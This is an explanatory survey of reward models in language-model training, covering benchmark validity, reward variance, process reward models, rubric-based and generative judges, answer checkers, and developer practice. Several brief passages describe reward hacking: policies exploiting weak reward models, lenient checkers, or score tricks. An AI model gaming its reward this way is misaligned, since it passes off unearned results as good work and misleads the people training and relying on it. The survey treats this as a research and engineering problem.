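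Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models and measured each trained policy's average score on nine tasks. Before training, the policy scored 54.1. Nine of the reward models came from the same family as the policy and had learned from comparisons for similar queries. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Across these nine, the published figures give a correlation of −0.26 between benchmark score and PPO result. The correlation between benchmark score and best-of-n result is 0.72, though the weakest of the nine accounts for much of that.

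The benchmark did identify bad reward models. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained a few on reversed labels. The worst of them scored 6.1 on the benchmark, and PPO with it lowered the policy's result to 38.0.

A high benchmark score did not guarantee good training results. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.9 on the benchmark and gave the best result of the 17 reward models in best-of-n selection. But PPO with it ended at 54.5, almost where the policy had started, and changing the KL penalty did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a successful reward model's training recipe to one's own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

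Frick and colleagues used human votes to compare models trained with different reward models. They had each of nine reward models choose preferred and rejected responses to 8,000 queries, then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each resulting set with DPO. They put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes. The best copy scored 1,216 and the worst 1,172, which means people would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. The original model scored 1,178, higher than four of the trained copies, although those differences were within the margin of error.

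With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The negative result for RewardBench may also be misleading, because Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that did well on it, and even a useful test can appear to predict nothing among models with similar scores. *R-Align* has the same problem, since the accuracies on one of the benchmarks were all between 73% and 76%.

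Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the result better than its average score. Using low scores across categories raised the highest correlation to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. When they corrected the votes for style, accuracy on human preferences became slightly less predictive, while accuracy on checkable answers predicted the result as well as before. Accuracy on human preferences may therefore partly reflect a shared taste for certain styles.

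The correlations for *Personalized RewardBench* are low, though higher than those of the two other benchmarks in the same test. All the rank correlations it reports are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that it compared only six reward models. With so few models, correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

### An accurate reward model that teaches slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give one reason accuracy is not enough for training. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the size of each training step depends on the gaps between them.

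Suppose two reward models both rank the four Titanic answers correctly:

| Response | Probability | Wide scores | Narrow scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, correct | 0.3 | 2 | 2.00 |
| A, vague | 0.4 | 1 | 1.98 |
| C, confident but wrong | 0.2 | 0 | 1.96 |
| D, off topic | 0.1 | −1 | 1.94 |

Both have an accuracy of 100%. In the simplified training step used earlier, the push on each response is its probability times its advantage. With the wide scores, the average score is 0.9 and B's advantage is 1.1, so one step of size 1 raises B's probability from 30% to 38.5%. With the narrow scores, B's advantage is only 0.022, and the same step raises its probability to 30.2%.

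With a KL penalty, more training steps would not fully make up for this. At β = 1, the best policy gives the correct answer 63% of the time under the wide scores and 31% under the narrow ones. The two reward models are equally good for best-of-n. With either one, best-of-4 returns the correct answer whenever it is among the four draws, which happens 76% of the time. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n.

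The developer could multiply the narrow scores by 50, but this works only if they are narrow everywhere. Suppose instead that both reward models give gibberish a score of −2. Their scores then both range from −2 to 2 and look equally spread out on a benchmark that includes gibberish, but nearly all of the narrow model's range separates sensible answers from gibberish, which the policy never writes. Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so their results do not depend on the choice of units.

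They measure the spread by the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses. In the example it is 0.89 for the wide scores and 0.00036 for the narrow ones. Their first theorem concerns the time that training needs to raise the average of any reward, including true quality, by a fixed amount:

time ≥ constant × (average variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times larger. The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient shrinks with the variance, as in the example, where all the advantages are close to zero. A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly, but Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are also small, so training cannot leave the flat region soon.

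A second theorem compares a perfectly accurate reward model with a very inaccurate one. Suppose the inaccurate one gives an excellent response a very high score and ranks all the others in reverse order. With 1,000 possible responses, it orders only 0.2% of the pairs correctly. Training on its scores still quickly makes the excellent response more common if the policy already produces it often enough. Training on the accurate scores can be arbitrarily slow if they hardly differ among the likely responses. Both theorems assume exact gradients, and the second also assumes a separate adjustable number for each response, so they describe real training only approximately.

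Razin and colleagues experimented with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and a gold reward model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the gold scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
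| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy trained on the compressed scores improved much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate scores. In the first few passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models raised the gold score faster than training on the gold scores themselves. Accuracy became more important as training went on, because the gold score levelled off sooner with learned reward models than with gold scores, and could fall.

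After one pass, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. Its strongest correlation, 0.94, was with an average of the variance and overall accuracy. These figures come from only six reward models, and the negative value is largely due to the compressed one, which the researchers built to be accurate but slow. They note that accuracy and improvement are not always negatively related.

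The variance also depends on the policy, since a reward model may clearly separate the typical answers of one language model but give nearly equal scores to those of another. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The most effective reward model differed between language models and was not always the most accurate one. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in the scores it gave, but because it was inaccurate, it did not produce the largest rise in the gold score.

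This might help explain why Malik and colleagues got such poor PPO results from reward models of a different family, but they did not publish the variance of the scores. Before a long training run, a developer can check a reward model by drawing responses from the policy itself, having some of them judged, and looking at both the order of the scores and the gaps between them.

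## Reward models that reason, follow written criteria or check answers (from 2023)

The reward models described so far read a response once and return one learned number. Developers now often score each step of a response instead, have the reward model write an assessment before its verdict, give it written criteria, or use a program to check the answer. Many systems combine several of these methods.

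### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores every step of a response, which suits mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate the steps after it. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), a program puts a marker after each step, and the model scores all the steps in one pass. A step's score is the model's probability for "Yes" at that marker, divided by its combined probability for "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.75.

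As Lambert explains, the usual training data labels each step as right or wrong, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If the model assigns a wrong step a 0.8 probability of being right, the correct label has probability 0.2, and the step adds −ln 0.2 = 1.61 to the loss.

Best-of-n needs one number per response, so the program has to combine the step scores. Suppose one solution scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 on its four steps, and another scores 0.7 on all four.

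| Rule | First solution | Second solution | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.70 | second |
| Product | 0.22 | 0.24 | second |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.70 | first |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.70 | first |

Taking the minimum of the step scores gives a solution a low score if even one step is bad, while taking the mean lets good steps make up for it. The product also penalizes long solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60, which is lower than the 0.66 from four steps at 0.9.

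The right rule depends on where the labels came from. OpenAI paid people to label steps for PRM800K, a dataset it released in 2023. A cheaper method, Monte Carlo estimation, has a language model complete the solution several times from each step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. The label estimates the chance of success from that step, not whether the step is correct. A sound first step in a hard problem may lead to the right answer only 40% of the time, and a model may recover from a wrong step.

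Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared rules for turning step scores into one score for the whole response. When the reward model was trained on Monte Carlo labels, the last step's score worked best, since it estimates whether the finished answer is right. When the labels came from people or from a language model that judged each step, the minimum or product of the step scores worked better.

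Their results also show that best-of-n can be a misleading test of step scoring. They trained one process reward model on 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels and another on 264,000 with human labels. When each picked one of eight solutions, the Monte Carlo model averaged 65.9% on seven sets of questions and the human-label model 64.9%. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, the human-label model scored 56.5 and the Monte Carlo model 40.1. Best-of-n counts only the final answer, so it does not penalise a reward model for accepting a correct answer with faulty reasoning. In several public process reward models, the final step got the lowest score more than 40% of the time, which suggests that they were mostly judging the answer.

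Zhang and colleagues trained their own models only on solutions for which Monte Carlo estimation and a language model agreed on the location of the error. The resulting 72-billion-parameter process reward model reached 69.3% in best-of-8, compared with 68.9% for a reward model of the same size that scored the whole response and 66.2% for majority voting. A perfect selector would have reached 74.7%. Scoring the steps helped much more with locating errors, where the process reward model scored 78.3 and the whole-response model 38.9.

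### Step scores in 2026

Current reasoning models often notice a mistake and correct it. Under the minimum rule, the mistake still counts in full. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, instead estimate two probabilities for each step. The break probability, a, is the chance that the step makes a sound derivation unsound. The repair probability, b, is the chance that it fixes an unsound one. If p is the probability that the derivation was sound before the step, the new probability is

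p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b

If p starts at 0.9, a doubtful step with a = 0.5 and b = 0.1 lowers it to 0.46. If the next step corrects the error, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.8, p rises to 0.87. Gan and colleagues use the value of p after the last step as the score of the response. Because that value depends on all the earlier steps, a label for the final answer can also train the estimates of a and b for those steps.

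They tested best-of-n on 500 competition problems with six language models as generators and averaged the results for n from 8 to 128.

| Selector | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single draw | 64.4% |
| Reward model trained on a small set of step labels | 69.1% |
| Reward model trained only on final answers | 73.9% |
| The 7-billion-parameter model of Zhang and colleagues | 74.1% |
| Break and repair probabilities | 74.4% |

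The last three differ by half a point, so labels for final answers gave nearly all the benefit here. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found a wider spread with three older generators. Majority voting averaged 50.2%, two of the process reward models did worse (49.6% and 46.1%), and the best, the paper's own, reached 55.2%. Most of its advantage came from the weakest generator. With 64 samples from that generator, it was right 35.4% of the time, compared with 22.8% for majority voting. With 64 samples from the strongest generator, the figures were 71.4% and 70.6%.

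Step scores could be more useful in training, where a check of the final answer gives the policy nothing to learn from if every attempt fails. If a policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, all eight responses in a group are wrong 92% of the time. They all score 0, so GRPO gives each an advantage of 0. Gan and colleagues used step scores only for such groups. Average accuracy on six tests was 65.4%, compared with 63.0% for GRPO with the answer check alone. The whole gain came from AIME, a small set of competition problems, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 38.9%. On the other five tests, the average was slightly lower than with the check alone. Training with the simplest process reward model in the comparison did not improve the policy.

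*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) has more encouraging results for programs that analyse data over many steps. When only the outcome was rewarded, the responses lost variety and the reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps. The reward kept rising when process rewards were added, and the final model was more accurate on both tests.

Searching or training hard against step scores can still make results worse, as Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026) show in *From Correctness to Utility*. In beam search, a program extends several partial solutions, keeps those with the highest scores and extends them again. Guided by a standard process reward model, Llama 3.1 8B solved 44% of problems with 8 candidates but only 23% with 100. A policy trained on step scores alone improved at first and then collapsed. A model that predicts how much a partial solution raises other models' chance of success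 gave better results. If small models solve a problem 20% of the time from scratch and 50% of the time when given the first few lines, those lines score 0.3. When these scores guided beam search, accuracy rose to 73.6% with 100 candidates. The standard model had learned from an older set of Monte Carlo labels, so the comparison may understate what a better process reward model could do.

### Writing an assessment first

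A generative reward model is a language model that writes out an assessment and then gives its verdict as text. When judging answers about when the Titanic sank, for example, it can first write that the ship sank in April 1912 and then compare each answer with that date, whereas a model that outputs only a number has to check the year within a single pass. Developers can prompt an ordinary chat model to do this or train one for the purpose.

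There are three common ways to turn the text into a score:

- The model answers a question such as "Is this response correct?", and the program takes the probability of "Yes", as with the step scores above.
- The model gives a grade, for example from 1 to 10. The program draws several assessments and averages the grades, so 7, 8 and 6 give a score of 7. Averaging also separates responses that would get the same whole-number grade.
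- The model compares two responses at a time, and the program counts wins. Among 16 responses, a knockout tournament takes 15 assessments instead of the 120 needed for every pair, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best response.

When a model compares two responses, its verdict can depend on which one comes first. A program can run each comparison in both orders and accept the result only if the two verdicts agree, which doubles the amount of computation.

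Developers can train a generative reward model by rewarding correct verdicts. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) sampled assessments of 5,000 comparisons and gave each assessment +1 if its verdict matched the recorded preference and −1 if it did not, with a similar reward for following the required format. GRPO then made assessments with correct verdicts more probable. Nobody has to label the reasoning, but bad reasoning with a correct verdict receives the full reward. The *R-Align* results in the previous section suggest that this matters for training.

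The benefit depended on the starting model. The average on four benchmarks rose from 45.3% to 55.0% for Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model without much training in reasoning, but fell from 75.0% to 74.7% for Qwen3 8B, which already reasoned before answering.

Two systems from 2025 add a step before judging the responses. RM-R1 first classifies each query as chat or reasoning. It writes criteria for chat queries and works out its own solution to reasoning problems, then compares the responses. DeepSeek-GRM, a model with 27 billion parameters, writes principles suited to the query, critiques each response against them and then assigns grades. DeepSeek also measured the effect of more computation. The model's average score on four benchmarks was 69.9 with one assessment per item, 71.0 with 32 combined, and 72.8 when a second reward model discarded the weaker assessments.

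As with ensembles, combining assessments removes only the errors that differ between them. If each assessment is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of nine is right 90% of the time. If the model is always wrong on the same 30% of comparisons, adding assessments doesn't improve accuracy. The small gain in DeepSeek's test is closer to the second case.

Generative reward models tend to score lower than single-pass ones on reward model benchmarks, Lambert writes in the September 2026 edition of his book. Kawabata and Sugawara's best model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 71.0 on *RewardBench 2*, where the single-pass Skywork-Reward-V2 of the same size had scored 84.1. But the Skywork model was trained on 26 million comparisons and theirs on only 5,000, so the difference may come mostly from the data.

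### Written criteria

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging responses to one query. An expert or a language model writes the criteria and gives each one a weight. A language model then marks each criterion as met or not met, and the response's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all criteria.

Take the query "Explain to a ten-year-old why the Titanic sank", which has no single correct answer, and two possible responses.

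| Criterion | Weight | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that an iceberg damaged the hull and let water in | 3 | yes | yes |
| Explains how the water spread through the ship | 2 | yes | no |
| Uses words that a ten-year-old knows | 2 | yes | no |
| Contains no false statements | 3 | no | yes |
| Score | | 7/10 = 0.70 | 6/10 = 0.60 |

The rubric breaks a vague judgment into four easier ones, and the developer can see exactly why the first response won. The result depends on the weights. Here a response with a false statement beats an accurate one, but raising the weight of the last item from 3 to 5 changes the scores to 0.58 and 0.67 and reverses the order. A developer could also give 0 to any response that contains a false statement. Both fixes require someone to notice the problem, and qualities that the rubric leaves out add nothing to the score.

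Kawabata and Sugawara tested how much rubric quality matters. Their judge chose between two responses using a list of yes/no questions, without adding up points. The test pairs were hard ones in which the worse response had the more attractive style. Without a rubric, their trained Qwen3 judge chose correctly 61.0% of the time. With a random rubric written by the untrained Qwen3, it reached 62.4%, with a good one 74.7%, and with a bad one 49.3%. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because GPT-5 had rated the rubrics partly by how well they separated the preferred response from the rejected one. A rubric that pointed to the right answer was therefore more likely to count as good.

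Kawabata and Sugawara's remedy, C2, learns from ordinary comparisons which rubrics help. The base model writes 16 rubrics for each comparison, and the program measures the log-odds that the model gives the preferred response with and without each rubric. Suppose the model gives that response a probability of 0.6 without a rubric, so the log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 0.8 (log-odds 1.39) counts as helpful, and one that lowers it to 0.3 (log-odds −0.85) counts as misleading. One that lowers it to 0.55 counts as neither, since the preferred response still has the higher probability. Kawabata and Sugawara keep the most helpful and the most misleading rubric. They use these pairs to train one model to write helpful rubrics and another to recognise misleading ones and judge without them.

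They then used the finished system to choose data for training policies with DPO. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length.

| Policy | Before training | Trained with a reasoning judge | Trained with C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 12.8% | 19.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.4% | 38.2% | 40.9% |

The rubrics improved both the verdicts and the policies, though the gains were smaller for the stronger model. AlpacaEval uses a language model to pick the winners, so the results would not reveal any preference that this model shares with the judges used for training.

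### Checking the answer

Verifiable rewards, such as a point for matching the known answer or passing software tests, need no judgment of quality.

DeepSeek used such checks to train R1-Zero, a model it released with R1 in January 2025 and trained without human examples of reasoning. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning appeared between the right markers. DeepSeek said it avoided a neural reward model because the policy may learn to exploit one in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the reward model to keep up would take more computation and complicate the process.

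DeepSeek had also tried process reward models. It reported that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labels were too expensive to collect at scale. The later experiment by Zhou, Cao and Ye, in which training on step scores ended in collapse, is consistent with this account. DeepSeek still used learned reward models to train R1 on general preferences, because a program cannot check qualities such as whether a letter is tactful.

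A checker can reject right answers. If the known answer is 1/2, a checker that compares text rejects "0.5" and "one half". A checker can also accept answers that deserve no credit. A random guess on a question with four options passes a quarter of the time, and code can pass every test but still fail on inputs that the tests do not cover.

Like random mistakes by human judges, random errors by a checker usually narrow the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers without reversing it. Suppose accepted answers get a reward of 1 and rejected ones get 0. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, right answers average 0.8 and wrong ones 0.05. Right answers average more as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%. But if the checker always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the policy can learn to produce that kind whenever a problem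 is too hard.

A correct final answer can also come from flawed reasoning. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) graded the reasoning behind 996 correct answers to mathematics problems and gave 66 of them (6.6%) very low grades. Zhang and colleagues checked correct answers by hand in 2025 and found flawed reasoning more often on harder problems. An answer check gives all of these responses full reward. Process reward models are meant to catch them, but most of the public ones that Zhang and colleagues tested found the mistake less than half the time. Their own 7-billion-parameter model found it in 54% of cases, and their 72-billion-parameter model found it in 58%.

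Answer checking can be combined with generative reward models. For Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model released in January 2025, Moonshot AI trained two reward models to recognise correct answers written in unfamiliar forms. Both were given the known answer along with the response. In manual spot checks, the model that output a number was right about 84.4% of the time, and the one that reasoned first was right 98.5% of the time. Moonshot used the second model in training.

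### What developers report using

When training Qwen3 (May 2025), Alibaba used rules to score responses to reasoning problems and to instructions that a program can check. Where a reference answer existed but a rule might wrongly reject a good response, an earlier Qwen model graded the response against the reference. For open-ended queries without a reference, Alibaba trained an ordinary reward model on human preferences to give each response a single score.

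Moonshot moved away from that approach for Kimi K2 (July 2025). It used checks wherever it could. For open-ended queries, the model compared pairs of its own responses using rubrics, some of them written to prevent known tricks for raising the score. Moonshot kept training the model's judgment on tasks with checkable answers, hoping the improvement would carry over to more subjective judgments.

DeepSeek made a similar change within a year of R1. For DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025), it used rule-based rewards for reasoning and tasks involving tools. For everything else, it used a generative reward model with a separate rubric for each query. Nvidia also used a generative reward model for the chat training of Nemotron 3 Nano (December 2025), one that reasons about two responses before grading them. To save computation, Nvidia arranged the responses in a circle and compared each one only with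 its neighbours, so 16 responses needed 16 comparisons.

None of these four developers reported using process reward models as a main source of scores, although Alibaba's Qwen team had published some of the best in January 2025. Newer models have since replaced all of those named here, and their developers may have changed the mix of score sources again.

Much less is known about the leading closed models. OpenAI mentions a primary reward signal in its account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update but does not describe the model or rule that produces it. Anthropic's disclosures about exposed reasoning concern its reward function as a whole. None of these disclosures show how much of either company's training still depends on a single-pass reward model.

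### Cost and open-ended answers

For open-ended answers, the main argument for the single-pass score is that it takes less computation. A training run with two million responses needs two million scoring passes, and the reward model generates no text. A generative reward model that writes 500 tokens per response would produce a billion tokens, or 32 billion with 32 assessments per response. With best-of-n in a busy service, the user would also have to wait for the assessments. On the benchmarks, the extra computation has not yet given a clear advantage over a single-pass model trained on enough good comparisons.

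The extra computation matters less when the policy writes long responses. If a response contains 10,000 tokens of reasoning, a 500-token assessment adds only 5% to the text generated. A developer can also change a rubric in an afternoon, while changing what a single-pass model rewards usually takes new comparisons and another training run. These advantages may explain why Moonshot, DeepSeek and Nvidia all chose written assessments for open-ended queries in 2025, despite the benchmark results. None of them published a comparison that isolates the effect of this choice on the finished model.

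Developers can also use the slower method's judgments to train the faster one. Skywork-Reward-V2, for example, was trained with labels from language models. Developers collect those judgments once, and the finished reward model still scores each response in a single pass.
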